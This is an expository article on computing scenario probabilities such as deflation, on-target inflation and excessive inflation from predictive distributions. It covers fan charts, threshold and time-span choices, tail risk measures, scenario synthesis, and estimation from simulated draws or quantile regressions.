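# Scenario probabilities from predictive distributions: the chances of deflation, on-target inflation and excessive inflation

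## Predictive distributions and the probability of a band

A scenario probability is the chance that a variable such as inflation will fall within a given range at a future date. The range might be everything below zero, which is deflation, or a few points either side of a central bank's target. Forecasters usually start from a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities across all the values the variable may take, and add up the probability inside the range. Most of the examples come from central banks, whose job is to keep prices from rising too fast or too slowly, but the same method applies to output growth or unemployment.

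### From one number to a distribution

The most familiar kind of forecast is a point forecast, which gives one number for one date. The professional forecasters whom the ECB (2026) polled for the third quarter of 2026 expected, on average, euro-area inflation of 2.7% in 2026, 2.2% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028. None of them would have been very surprised by 2.5% in 2027, but the point forecast doesn't show how unlikely they thought 5% was.

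Whether a forecast user needs the whole distribution or only its mean depends on how the forecast will be used. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, used a loss function L(d, y), the loss from taking decision d when the outcome is y. Finding the decision with the lowest expected loss requires averaging L over all possible outcomes, and therefore knowing the probability of each. If the loss is quadratic in the outcome, however, the mean of the distribution is enough, whatever its shape. But if a central bank cares only about staying inside a range, so that the loss is 1 outside the range and 0 inside it, the expected loss is the probability of falling outside the range, which cannot be calculated from the mean alone.

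A distribution can be expressed as a density, a curve whose height at any value shows how concentrated probability is around that value. The probability of a range is the area under the curve over that range. For example, a forecast of inflation one year ahead might follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with an invented but plausible mean of 2% and standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The density at 2% is then about 0.27. This is probability per percentage point, not a probability itself, so a band 0.1 percentage points wide around 2% has a probability of about 2.7%.

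The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, is more convenient for scenario probabilities. It is written F(x) and gives the probability of an outcome at or below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. In the example, F(2) is 0.5. A quantile is the value of x at which the CDF reaches a given probability. Here the 5% quantile is about −0.5%, which means inflation has a 5% chance of being lower than that, and the 95% quantile is about 4.5%.

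A predictive distribution differs from a histogram of past outcomes because it uses today's information and should change when that information changes. Pfarrhofer (2021), in *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions*, plotted quarterly US inflation from 1948 to 2020, at annual rates. The median was 3.0%, and one quarter in ten was above 7.3%, but none of those quarters came after 1987. A forecaster who had kept using the histogram would have continued to give a 10% chance to inflation above 7.3%, which did not occur for more than thirty years.

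### Spread, lean and tails

Variance measures a distribution's spread as the average squared distance from the mean, 2.25 in the example, and the standard deviation is its square root. The spread normally grows with the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, because more can happen in the meantime. Wallis found that the errors of the Bank of England's mean inflation forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points for the current quarter and 0.42 a year ahead.

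Skewness is the lopsidedness of a distribution. A distribution with positive skew has a longer upper tail, so large surprises are more likely to be high than low. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), the Bank of England's own account, gives an example. In 1997 several British building societies became banks and gave their members windfall gains. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought they were much more likely to spend more than that than less. This was an upside risk to consumer spending, one of the components of the Bank's forecast. With positive skew, the mode (the single most likely value) is lowest, followed by the median and then the mean. The ECB measures skew by a similar gap, subtracting forecasters' point forecasts from the means of the distributions they report.

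A distribution with fat tails has more probability far from its centre than a normal distribution with the same variance. A forecaster whose inflation distribution has fat tails expects inflation to be unremarkable in most years and extreme in a few. Skewness and fat tails can occur together, as they did in some of Pfarrhofer's one-year-ahead distributions for the United States during the global financial crisis, which were skewed downward.

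### The band formula

The rule for turning a distribution into a scenario probability takes one line. An outcome at or below b is either at or below a, or between a and b. The probabilities of those two cases must add up to F(b), so:

- probability of a band from a to b = F(b) − F(a)
- probability of the tail below a = F(a)
- probability of the tail above b = 1 − F(b)

(With a continuous distribution it makes no difference whether the band includes its endpoints. With published inflation, which statistical offices round to one decimal, it can.)

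Pfarrhofer used three inflation bands: deflation (below 0%), target (1% to 3%) and excessive inflation (above 4%). In the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the 0% threshold is (0 − 2)/1.5 = −1.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the 1%, 3% and 4% thresholds are at −0.67, +0.67 and +1.33. A table of the standard normal distribution gives F(0) = 0.091, F(1) = 0.252, F(3) = 0.748 and F(4) = 0.909. The probability of deflation is therefore 9.1%. The probability of the target band is F(3) − F(1), or 49.5% when calculated from unrounded values, and the probability of excessive inflation is 1 − F(4), or 9.1%.

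The three probabilities add up to about 68%. The other 32% is the probability that inflation is between 0 and 1% or between 3 and 4%, ranges that none of the three definitions covers. The probability of on-target inflation can therefore fall without a rise in the probability of deflation or excessive inflation, because the probability of these uncovered ranges can rise instead.

The next table applies the same thresholds to four distributions. The second has half the standard deviation of the worked example, as a forecast at a shorter horizon might. The skewed one is a two-piece normal, the form the Bank of England chose for its forecasts. It joins halves of two bell curves at a common peak, here 2%. The lower half comes from a curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the upper half from one with a standard deviation of 2. The last is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom,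 a standard fat-tailed curve, rescaled to have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Distribution | Below 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, s.d. 1.5 | 9.1% | 16.1% | 49.5% | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| Normal, s.d. 0.75 | 0.4% | 8.7% | 81.8% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Skewed upwards | 1.5% | 9.1% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Fat-tailed, s.d. 1.5 | 5.2% | 11.4% | 66.8% | 11.4% | 5.2% |

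The skewed distribution has the same peak as the normal one at the top, almost the same standard deviation (1.54 against 1.5) and almost the same chance of hitting the target. But its chance of deflation is one in sixty-six rather than one in eleven, and its chance of excessive inflation is more than twice as high. A policymaker who saw only the peak and the spread would miss these differences.

Fat tails can raise or lower a tail probability, depending on where the threshold is. The probability of deflation is lower in the fat-tailed row than in the normal one. With the variance held fixed, a distribution that puts more probability very far out must also put more near the centre and less in the regions in between, where the 0% threshold lies. Further out, the fat-tailed distribution gives the higher probability, with about a 0.5% chance of inflation below −3%, compared with 0.04% under the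 normal.

### From fan charts to risk management

The American Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked forecasters for the probabilities of ranges since 1968, according to Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. Central banks were slower to publish anything similar. From 1993 the Bank of England printed its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded area, which extended one average absolute forecast error above and below the line. Outcomes should have landed inside the area a little over half the time. Britton and colleagues reported that readers often mistook its edges for the limits of what could happen and made too much of small shifts in the line.

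In February 1996 the Bank replaced this with the fan chart. Its dark central band holds 10% of the probability, and each successively lighter pair of bands adds another 10%, until the fan covers 90%. The format spread, and by 2025 almost three quarters of 25 central banks used fan charts, according to the Bank for International Settlements survey *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026).

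A fan chart implies scenario probabilities but does not show them directly. To estimate the chance of inflation above 4%, a reader had to find the 4% line, count the bands above it and guess how much of each pair's 10% probability lay in the upper band, since a skewed fan divides it unequally. The last 10% lay outside the fan, where no bands were drawn. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent forecaster in London, published probabilities directly. *The Performance of National Institute Economic Forecasts* (1996) records that the institute began publishing the probability that the government would meet its inflation target in November 1995. From February 1996, the institute printed a table of probabilities for successive ranges of inflation.

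These probabilities already existed when Kilian and Manganelli (2002), in *The Central Banker as a Risk Manager*, proposed a general reason for wanting them. They observed that central bankers talked constantly about upside and downside risks to price stability but had no formal tools for measuring them, whereas financial firms used such tools every day. Readers of a fan chart had to judge the risks by eye. Kilian and Manganelli proposed treating the central banker as a risk manager who tries to keep inflation within bounds and therefore needs to know the probability that it will fall below or rise above them. They used bounds of 0% and 2% as an illustration. Applied to monthly US data from 1947 to 2001, their model gave an average probability of 68% for inflation above 2% in the following month and 13.6% for deflation, which leaves only about 18% for the range between. They estimated the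 model on the whole period, so nobody could have produced these probabilities at the time. Kilian and Manganelli were not satisfied with probabilities alone, because a probability doesn't show how far inflation will overshoot.

Central banks also use the word "scenario" to mean a narrative scenario, a described course of events such as a war that drives up the price of oil. In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its baseline forecast with three of these. Adrian and colleagues point out that such narratives usually come without probabilities, while predictive distributions supply probabilities with little economic explanation. Deflation here is a band of inflation outcomes, so its scenario probability covers every course of events that could lead to it, such as a collapse in oil prices or a banking crisis.

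### A right distribution and a right probability

The 9.1% chance of deflation comes from a full distribution, which can itself be checked. Wallis did this for the Bank of England's distributions by finding where actual inflation fell in each one. If the forecasts are correct, outcomes should fall equally often in every tenth of the distribution over a long run.

One can also test the probability of a single event without testing the rest of the distribution. For deflation, this means checking whether it followed about one time in eleven when forecasters gave it a 9.1% probability, and whether they gave it a higher probability before the occasions when it occurred than before those when it did not. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* took this approach, extracting from the fan charts the probability that inflation would exceed its target and comparing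 it with outcomes.

A predictive distribution can be wrong and still give the right probability for a particular band. Suppose inflation follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster states the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5. The stated chance of deflation is then 9.1%, when it should be 2.3%, but the stated chance of inflation above 2% is 50%, which is right. A distribution that is right everywhere gives the right probability for every band, but that is hard to verify. Wallis had 22 year-ahead outcomes, and an event with a probability of 9.1% should occur in about two of them.

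## Choosing the thresholds, the time span and the measure of risk

The 9.1% chance of deflation in the worked example is the probability that inflation, measured by one price index over one time span, is below 0%. Forecasters define such events differently, so one forecast can give very different probabilities for events with the same name.

### Where to put the thresholds

Kilian and Manganelli took their bounds of 0% and 2% from the European Central Bank, which at the time defined price stability as inflation below 2% and also wanted to avoid deflation. They noted that 1% might also be a reasonable lower bound. Canada's target range was then 1% to 3%, as was New Zealand's, which had recently raised its lower bound from 0%. Pfarrhofer also uses a target band of 1% to 3%, but he counts inflation as excessive only from 4%. *Inflation Target at Risk* (Wang, Oka and Zhu, 2024) models the probability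 of crossing each threshold directly. It uses 0% to 4% for headline inflation, which covers all consumer prices, and 1% to 3% for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

The next table applies these choices to the normal distribution with mean 2% and standard deviation 1.5.

| Thresholds | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and Manganelli (0, 2) | 9.1% | 40.9% | 50.0% |
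| Pfarrhofer (0, 1 to 3, 4) | 9.1% | 49.5% | 9.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, headline (0, 4) | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, core (1, 3) | 25.2% | 49.5% | 25.2% |

The same forecast gives a 41% chance of acceptable inflation in the top row and 82% in another. The top row's upper bound of 2% is at the centre of the distribution, so half the probability counts as excessive. That makes sense if 2% is a ceiling. In 2021, however, the ECB replaced its ceiling with a target of 2% and began treating misses on either side as equally undesirable. With such a target, an upper bound of 2% would give a 50% chance of excessive inflation even if the forecast were centred exactly on the target.

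The comparison in the core row is a little unfair because core inflation usually varies less than headline inflation. If its standard deviation were half as large, 0.75, the chance of core inflation between 1% and 3% would be 81.8%, the same as for headline inflation between 0% and 4%. The band therefore has to suit the index. For the same reason, Adrian and colleagues had to convert a New York Fed distribution for headline consumer prices before comparing it with a Federal Reserve Board forecast of core inflation on a different index.

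### One quarter or the whole year

Inflation "a year ahead" can mean the annualised change of a single future quarter, which is the rise in prices between the third and fourth quarters from now, put on a yearly scale. It can also mean the average over the whole horizon, from today to four quarters from now. If P₀ is today's price level and P₄ the level four quarters on, the two rates (in logarithms, as economists usually compute them) are:

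- single quarter: 400 × ln(P₄/P₃)
- whole horizon: 100 × ln(P₄/P₀), which equals the mean of the four annualised quarterly rates

Suppose the four quarterly rates are independent of one another, each normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so any one quarter has a 15.9% chance of being negative. High and low quarters partly cancel in the four-quarter average, whose standard deviation is 2/√4 = 1. Zero is then two standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a negative average is only 2.3%. The chance of landing between 1% and 3% rises from 38% for a single quarter to 68% for the average. Two forecasters who report a 15.9% and a 2.3% chance of deflation may therefore have the same predictive distribution, with one referring to a single quarter and the other to the average.

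Real inflation is persistent, meaning that a low quarter tends to follow another low quarter, and then the misses cancel less. The table keeps the distribution of every single quarter as it was and changes only the correlation between neighbouring quarters. (The correlation fades with distance: if it is 0.5 between neighbours, it is 0.25 between quarters two apart.)

| Correlation between neighbouring quarters | One given quarter below 0 | Four-quarter average below 0 | Two successive quarters both below 0 |
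|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 15.9% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

These probabilities assume that inflation in the latest quarter is unknown. Persistence also makes that figure useful for forecasting. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a negative four-quarter average is 7.0% if inflation in the quarter just ended was 2%, and 13.0% if it was zero.

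The choice of time span visibly affected a forecast from December 2007. Staff at the New York Fed put the probability of negative US growth in 2008 at roughly 15%, comparing average output in 2008 with average output in 2007. That measure depends partly on growth during 2007, which was nearly over. Adrian and colleagues wanted to measure growth from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2008. They converted the staff's figures and fitted a smooth curve to them, which gave a probability of 25%, though the curve may account for some of the increase.

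### Events that depend on a path

Central banks fear lasting deflation more than a single negative quarter, so the relevant event may be deflation in several successive quarters. Its probability cannot be calculated from separate distributions for each quarter. In the last column of the table, the chance of two negative quarters in a row ranges from 2.5% to 15.9%, although each quarter has the same distribution in every row. The chance of four in a row is 0.06% if the quarters are independent and 15.9% if they are perfectly correlated.

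Persistence instead lowers the chance of at least one negative quarter in the year, from 49.9% if the quarters are independent to 15.9% if they move in lockstep. A fan chart is consistent with all of these numbers because it shows the spread at each date but not how outcomes at different dates are related.

The forecaster needs a joint distribution, normally in the form of joint draws. Each draw is one simulated path for inflation through all the quarters. The probability of a year of deflation is the share of paths that stay below zero throughout the year.

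The same problem arises with events that involve two variables, such as stagflation, which combines high inflation with weak activity. Adrian and colleagues had separate distributions for US growth and inflation and joined them with a normal copula, a formula that links two distributions through a correlation. They call this approach second-best, since it assumes that extreme outcomes have no special tendency to occur together. They also note that research on the tails of single variables is much more advanced than research on joint tails.

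### How likely and how bad

To capture the size of a miss as well as its probability, Kilian and Manganelli turned to a family of measures from finance. For deflation, with a lower threshold L, the measure can be written as:

D(α) = ∫ (L − x)^α dF(x), taken over all outcomes x below L

For each outcome below the threshold, one takes the distance to the threshold, raises it to the power α, and averages the result over the whole distribution, with outcomes on the safe side counting as zero. The measure of excessive inflation does the same with x − U above an upper threshold U. Wang and colleagues, who adopt both measures, interpret the exponent as the degree of aversion to risk. Its special cases are:

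- α = 0: every miss counts as 1, whatever its size, and D is the scenario probability F(L).
- α = 1: D is the expected excess, here the average number of percentage points below the threshold. It equals the probability of a miss times the average size of a miss.
- α = 2: D is the target semi-variance. Distances are squared, so inflation four points below the threshold weighs sixteen times as much as inflation one point below.

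The variance, finance's traditional measure of risk, did not suit central banks because it treats deviations above and below the mean alike. Kilian and Manganelli pointed out that even if only deviations on one side of the mean were counted, inflation swinging between 0% and 2% would look as risky as inflation swinging between 2% and 4%. Measuring deviations from a fixed threshold instead of the mean removes this problem.

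Two forecasts can give the same chance of deflation but differ greatly in how severe that deflation would be. For example, the normal distribution gives a 9.1% chance of deflation. The fat-tailed distribution from the earlier table gives the same chance when it is stretched but still centred on 2%.

| | Normal | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deflation (α = 0) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Expected excess below zero (α = 1) | 0.06 points | 0.14 points |
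| Average inflation when it is negative | −0.7% | −1.5% |
| Target semi-variance (α = 2) | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The forecasts are equally risky when measured by the scenario probability, but the fat-tailed one is about twice as risky when measured by the expected excess and about nine times as risky when measured by the target semi-variance. The fat-tailed forecast's risk measure would be infinite at α = 3.

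Value at risk, a measure used in finance, also summarises a tail. It is a quantile, so its probability is fixed and its threshold changes from one forecast to the next, whereas a scenario probability is calculated for a fixed threshold. On a single date the two carry the same information, as Kilian and Manganelli showed, but over time they form different series. In the normal example, the 5% value at risk is inflation of about −0.5%. If the standard deviation falls by half, the chance of deflation falls from 9.1% to 0.4%, and the 5% value at risk rises to about 0.8%.

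Value at risk is measured in percentage points of inflation, which Kilian and Manganelli thought central bankers would find more natural. The Federal Reserve Board's staff used it in December 2018, in an exhibit that Adrian and colleagues reproduce. The staff put the 5% quantile of the error in their year-ahead forecast of consumer price inflation at −1.4 percentage points. But the quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so it shares the probability's main weakness. To address this, Kilian and Manganelli proposed the tail conditional expectation, shown in the third row of the table.

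A probability on its own can also exaggerate the risk in calm times, making a calm year look more dangerous than a turbulent one. Suppose the upper threshold is 2% and, in a calm year, inflation has a predicted mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The chance of exceeding the threshold is 84%, but the expected excess is only 0.3 points. In a turbulent year with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance is only 50%, but the expected excess is 1.2 points.

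That is a defect, and it is worst when the threshold lies close to the centre of the distribution, as 2% usually does. But the probability is easier to state and to check. Stating it requires no exponent, and checking it requires only a record of whether inflation exceeded 2%. An expected excess is harder to check because it depends heavily on rare, large misses, and a record of twenty or thirty forecasts may not contain any.

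Publishing the probability for a second threshold recovers much of the missing information. The two forecasts in the table agree on the chance of inflation below 0%, but the chance of inflation below −2% is 0.4% under the normal forecast and 2.0% under the fat-tailed one. Integrating the probability of inflation below each threshold over all thresholds from zero downwards gives exactly the expected excess.

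### Bands and stories

None of these measures shows how deflation would come about, and policy committees mostly argue about explanations, so more central banks have turned to narrative scenarios. In the BIS survey of 25 central banks, the share using them rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had urged the Bank of England to prefer them to fan charts. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its single forecast with two scenarios about American trade policy, without assigning them probabilities.

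The New York Fed's staff had long weighted their scenarios by judgment. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) introduced the Scenario Synthesis, which calculates the weights instead. Adrian and colleagues applied it to the Federal Reserve's own scenarios.

For example, a bank might have two scenarios for the coming year. In one, energy prices hold steady and the chance of deflation is 2%. In the other, oil prices collapse and the chance is 30%. The bank also has a statistical model that assumes nothing about oil and gives a 7.6% chance of deflation overall. If w is the weight on the collapse scenario, then 30w + 2(1 − w) = 7.6, which gives w = 0.2. If the model gave 40% instead, no weight would work, and the bank would need a scenario with a higher chance of deflation. With three scenarios and only one probability to match, many sets of weights would fit.

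The real method matches whole distributions. Each scenario, and the baseline forecast too, has its own predictive distribution with density pⱼ(y). The synthesis is their weighted average, f(y) = Σ αⱼ pⱼ(y), where the weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A reference distribution with density p(y), from a statistical model, a survey or judgment, represents all the risks together. The weights are those that make f most like p, measured by:

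concordance = ∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

The concordance is the share of wrong guesses when someone sees a value and guesses whether it came from f or p. A coin toss decides which distribution the value is drawn from, and the guesser picks f or p with odds given by their densities at that value. The concordance reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the distributions are identical, since the guesses are then no better than chance.

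Adrian and colleagues added a mild penalty against zero weights, and a rule that no scenario may outweigh the baseline.

The method needs a full distribution for every scenario, but central banks usually publish only a single path for each. Adrian and colleagues therefore shifted the baseline's distribution to centre it on each scenario's path, which gives a financial crisis the same symmetrical spread as a normal year. The scenarios must also differ in the variable of interest. Most importantly, the reference distribution must be good, because its errors carry over into the weights.

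The weight a scenario receives can depend heavily on the reference distribution. In December 2007, the Federal Reserve's staff had a "credit crunch" scenario in which growth over the next year was −0.4%. This scenario received a weight of 24% when the reference was the New York Fed's pessimistic distribution, but only about 1% when it was the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents saw little danger. Neither match was very good (0.430 and 0.452), because the scenarios were too mild for the New York Fed's distribution and not optimistic enough for the survey's.

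The 24% deserves some caution because the baseline and two upbeat scenarios received exactly the same weight, which suggests that the rule protecting the baseline was keeping all three weights down. One of the upbeat scenarios alone also matched the survey better (0.469) than the whole synthesis did, which could hardly have happened if the weights had been unconstrained.

According to Adrian and colleagues, the weights can be read as probabilities of the stories only if the same model generates the scenarios and the reference, and the stories are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. The 20% in the toy case is the probability of an oil collapse only if oil prices must either hold steady or collapse. Otherwise a weight shows how useful a story is for reproducing the reference, given the other stories. In December 2007 a "greater housing correction" got less than 1% against either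 reference because its growth path was so close to the baseline that it added little. Adrian and colleagues warn against concluding from this that housing risks were unimportant.

Matching inflation as well as growth can change the scenario weights considerably. For December 2018, matching growth alone gave a "foreign slowdown" scenario a weight of 17%, while matching both growth and core inflation gave it 38%. The weight rose because the reference had lower inflation than the baseline, and the slowdown was the scenario that combined weak growth with low inflation. A "supply constraints" scenario, with core inflation of 2.6%, got less than 1%.

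Central banks have begun to use the method on current forecasts. A Bank of England team applied it to the three scenarios that replaced the Bank's baseline in April 2026, and found that at a three-year horizon the scenarios captured about 87% of the inflation risk in a survey of businesses. At the ECB, *Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026) presented scenario synthesis in November 2026 as an aid to assessing risks. The ECB's projections that year already included milder, adverse and severe scenarios for energy prices alongside the baseline. The slides *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) describe these scenarios as based on percentiles. A percentile can indicate how unusual an oil price is, but it is not the probability of an inflation outcome, because inflation also depends on wages, demand and the central bank's response.

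Another approach uses a single model to generate both the scenarios and their probabilities. Schröder (2026), in *Multivariate uncertainty and distributional transmission*, applied the geopolitical shock that preceded Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the economy as it stood in January 2022 and again in December 2025, shortly before the war between the United States and Iran. The same shock raised the probability of stagflation less from the 2025 starting point.

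## Computing the probability from simulated draws or from quantiles

The worked examples used distributions with a known formula, so finding the probability of a band took one subtraction. Forecasting models rarely give such a formula. A stochastic-volatility model, in which the size of the shocks changes randomly over time, usually produces a long list of simulated future values, called draws. Quantile regression, which fits a separate equation to each chosen quantile, produces a short list of quantiles. The forecaster has to work out F(0), F(1), F(3) and F(4) from the draws or the quantiles.

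### Counting draws

The computer simulates many random values of future inflation from the model, called draws. The estimated probability of a scenario is the share of draws that fall in its band. If 150 of 3,000 draws are below zero, the estimated chance of deflation is 5%.

A second run with fresh random numbers might put 138 draws below zero, or 161. When the draws are independent, the standard error from simulation is:

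√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the probability. For p = 5% and n = 3,000 it is 0.4 percentage points, so about nine runs in ten give an answer between 4.3% and 5.7%. The error is larger for a probability of 50% (0.9 points), but rare events suffer more in proportion. An event with a probability of 0.4% turns up in about 12 of the 3,000 draws, give or take three or four, which is an error of nearly 30%. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

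The formula understates the error if neighbouring draws are correlated. Bayesian models usually generate draws in a chain, each starting from the one before. If the correlation between whether one draw is in the band and whether the next one is equals 0.5, and fades with distance as in the earlier inflation example, 3,000 draws give only as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and the error rises to 0.7 points. This is one reason for thinning a chain. Pfarrhofer discarded the first 3,000 draws and kept every third one of the next 9,000.

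More draws cannot remove the uncertainty about a model's parameters, which are estimated from limited past data. Suppose the forecaster in the normal example estimated the mean of 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points. If every draw uses a mean of exactly 2%, the simulation ignores this uncertainty and the chance of deflation converges to 9.1%. To account for the uncertainty, the forecaster must draw a new mean for each simulated value of inflation, then draw the value around that mean. This raises the variance of inflation from 2.25 to 2.5 and the chance of deflation to 10.3%. The effect is proportionally larger further into the tail, where the chance of inflation below −2% rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

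Bayesian estimation produces parameter draws automatically. Users of classical quantile regression could get something similar by re-estimating the model on resampled data, but Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024) observe in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions* that users don't do this in practice.

The chance of deflation would be 15.9% with a mean of 1.5% and 4.8% with a mean of 2.5%, and even the 10.3% figure does not show this dependence. The simulation error with 3,000 draws is about half a percentage point.

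The bands around Pfarrhofer's published scenario probabilities show only simulation error, so they are not a range of this kind. He took 3,000 draws from each one-year-ahead predictive distribution, computed the share in each of the three scenarios, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The published bands run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,000 results. Their width depends only on p and n. A good model and a bad one that both give a 5% chance of deflation would have the same band, about 1.3 percentage points wide. Pooling all three million draws would have cut the standard error to about 0.01 points without making the forecasts more reliable.

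### From a list of quantiles to a CDF

Each quantile gives one point on the cumulative distribution function F. If the 5% quantile is −0.4 and the 10% quantile is 0.2, then F(−0.4) = 5% and F(0.2) = 10%. Zero lies between these quantiles, so the chance of deflation is between 5% and 10%. A more precise figure depends on how the forecaster interpolates between them.

Mitchell and colleagues join neighbouring points with straight lines. If qⱼ and qⱼ₊₁ are neighbouring quantiles with probabilities τⱼ and τⱼ₊₁, then for any x between them:

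F(x) = τⱼ + (τⱼ₊₁ − τⱼ) × (x − qⱼ)/(qⱼ₊₁ − qⱼ)

Zero is 0.4 points above the lower quantile, and the gap between the quantiles is 0.6 points. Linear interpolation gives a chance of deflation of 5% + 5% × 0.4/0.6, or 8.3%. This spreads the probability evenly between the two quantiles, whereas in most distributions the density rises towards the centre. A normal curve through the same two points gives 8.0%. The difference is small because the quantiles are close together. If the forecaster had estimated only the 5% and 25% quantiles, the chance of deflation could have been anywhere between 5% and 25%, and the choice of curve would have mattered much more.

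A cruder approach treats the estimated quantiles as equally likely outcomes, which makes the CDF a step function. It stays at 5% from −0.4 until it jumps at 0.2, so the estimated chance of deflation is 5%. Mitchell and colleagues compared this approach with joining the quantiles with straight lines because one existing method for Bayesian quantile regressions is equivalent to the cruder approach, apart from a final round of smoothing.

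### Beyond the last quantile

Suppose the same forecast has a 90% quantile of 3.3 and a 95% quantile of 3.8, and the forecaster estimated no higher quantiles. The chance of inflation above 4% is then between zero and 5%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, because there is no higher quantile to interpolate to.

Mitchell and colleagues attach a normal tail, choosing its mean and standard deviation so that it passes through the two outermost quantiles. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, use a Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls as a power of the value's distance from the median:

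P(Y > y) = P(Y > c) × ((y − m)/(c − m))^(−ν)

Here m is the median, c is the point where the tail begins, and ν is the tail exponent. A smaller ν means a fatter tail.

The next table shows what four assumptions imply. All of them pass through 3.3 and 3.8. (The Pareto tail uses a median of 2, which makes ν about 2.1.)

| Shape of the upper tail | Above 4% | Above 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Last straight line continued | 3.0% | 0% |
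| Normal | 3.7% | 0.06% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Pareto | 4.0% | 0.9% |

The 4% threshold is only 0.2 points beyond the last quantile, and the probabilities under the different tail assumptions are within one percentage point of one another. At 6%, the two fat tails give a probability at least ten times as high as the normal tail does, although all the curves match every quantile that the forecaster estimated near the tail. Mitchell and colleagues also tried a Student's t and an extreme-value distribution in place of the normal, and their forecasts of US output growth looked and performed much the same. That is reassuring for thresholds close to the data, but forecasts for thresholds two or three points further out are seldom tested.

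More extreme quantiles, such as the 1% and 99%, are hard to estimate because a hundred quarters of data contain about one observation beyond each. In simulations, Mitchell and colleagues found that 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five, worked best. Four were too few, and 99 produced a worse fitted distribution than 19 because the extra quantiles were so noisy.

The Pareto method also has few observations to work with. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang let ν change with economic conditions, but they use the most extreme tenth of observations to estimate how it changes. They report that their method beat existing methods in simulations modelled on US data, and that over a long span of US history, actual growth fell within its predicted quantiles about as often as it should have.

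### Smoothing the quantiles into a curve

Joining the quantiles with straight lines gives a usable CDF but a jagged density, and estimation error in each quantile makes the density more jagged. Forecasters therefore often smooth the whole distribution, which also determines the shape of the tails.

Kernel smoothing places a small bell curve on each estimated quantile and averages the curves. With k quantiles q₁ to qₖ and a bandwidth h, which is the standard deviation of each small curve, a simple version is:

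F(x) = (1/k) Σ Φ((x − qⱼ)/h)

where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The attraction is that nobody has to choose a family of distributions in advance. Gaglianone and Lima (2012), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, estimated densities for US unemployment without assuming such a family, and Pfarrhofer cites them as a precedent for applying a Gaussian kernel to his 19 quantiles.

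The bandwidth still has to be chosen, and the choice can change a scenario probability by several percentage points. When the 19 quantiles come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the true chance of deflation is 9.1%. A bandwidth of 0.25 points gives 7.3%, 0.5 gives 8.2%, and 1 gives 11.6%. A narrow bandwidth puts too little probability in the tails because no quantile lies beyond 95%. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the estimated chance of inflation above 6% is below 0.01%, when the true chance is 0.4%. A wide bandwidth spreads out the whole distribution.

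Pfarrhofer took random draws from the smoothed distribution and counted how many fell in each scenario, which introduced simulation error into the probabilities from quantile forecasts. The formula above could have been used to compute them directly.

The more common method fits a single curve with a few parameters. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, made it popular in a study of US output growth. They argued that approximation error and estimation noise make raw quantiles hard to turn into a distribution, and fitted a skewed t-distribution, whose density is:

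f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1), with z = (y − μ)/σ

The first factor, t, is the density of a Student's t distribution, and the second, T, is the CDF of another Student's t distribution. The CDF rises from 0 to 1, so multiplying by it shrinks one side of the curve more than the other, which produces the skew. The parameters control location (μ), scale (σ), skew (α) and fatness of the tails (ν). If α is zero, the curve is an ordinary Student's t, and if ν is also infinite, it is normal.

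The fit takes three steps:

1. Estimate the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles for the date in question.
2. For any trial values of μ, σ, α and ν, compute the same four quantiles of the skewed t and add up the squared gaps.
3. Search for the values that make this sum smallest.

Scenario probabilities then come from the fitted CDF. A distribution with four parameters can usually match four quantiles very closely, so the fit adds little error at those points. The probabilities between and beyond them depend on the distribution's functional form.

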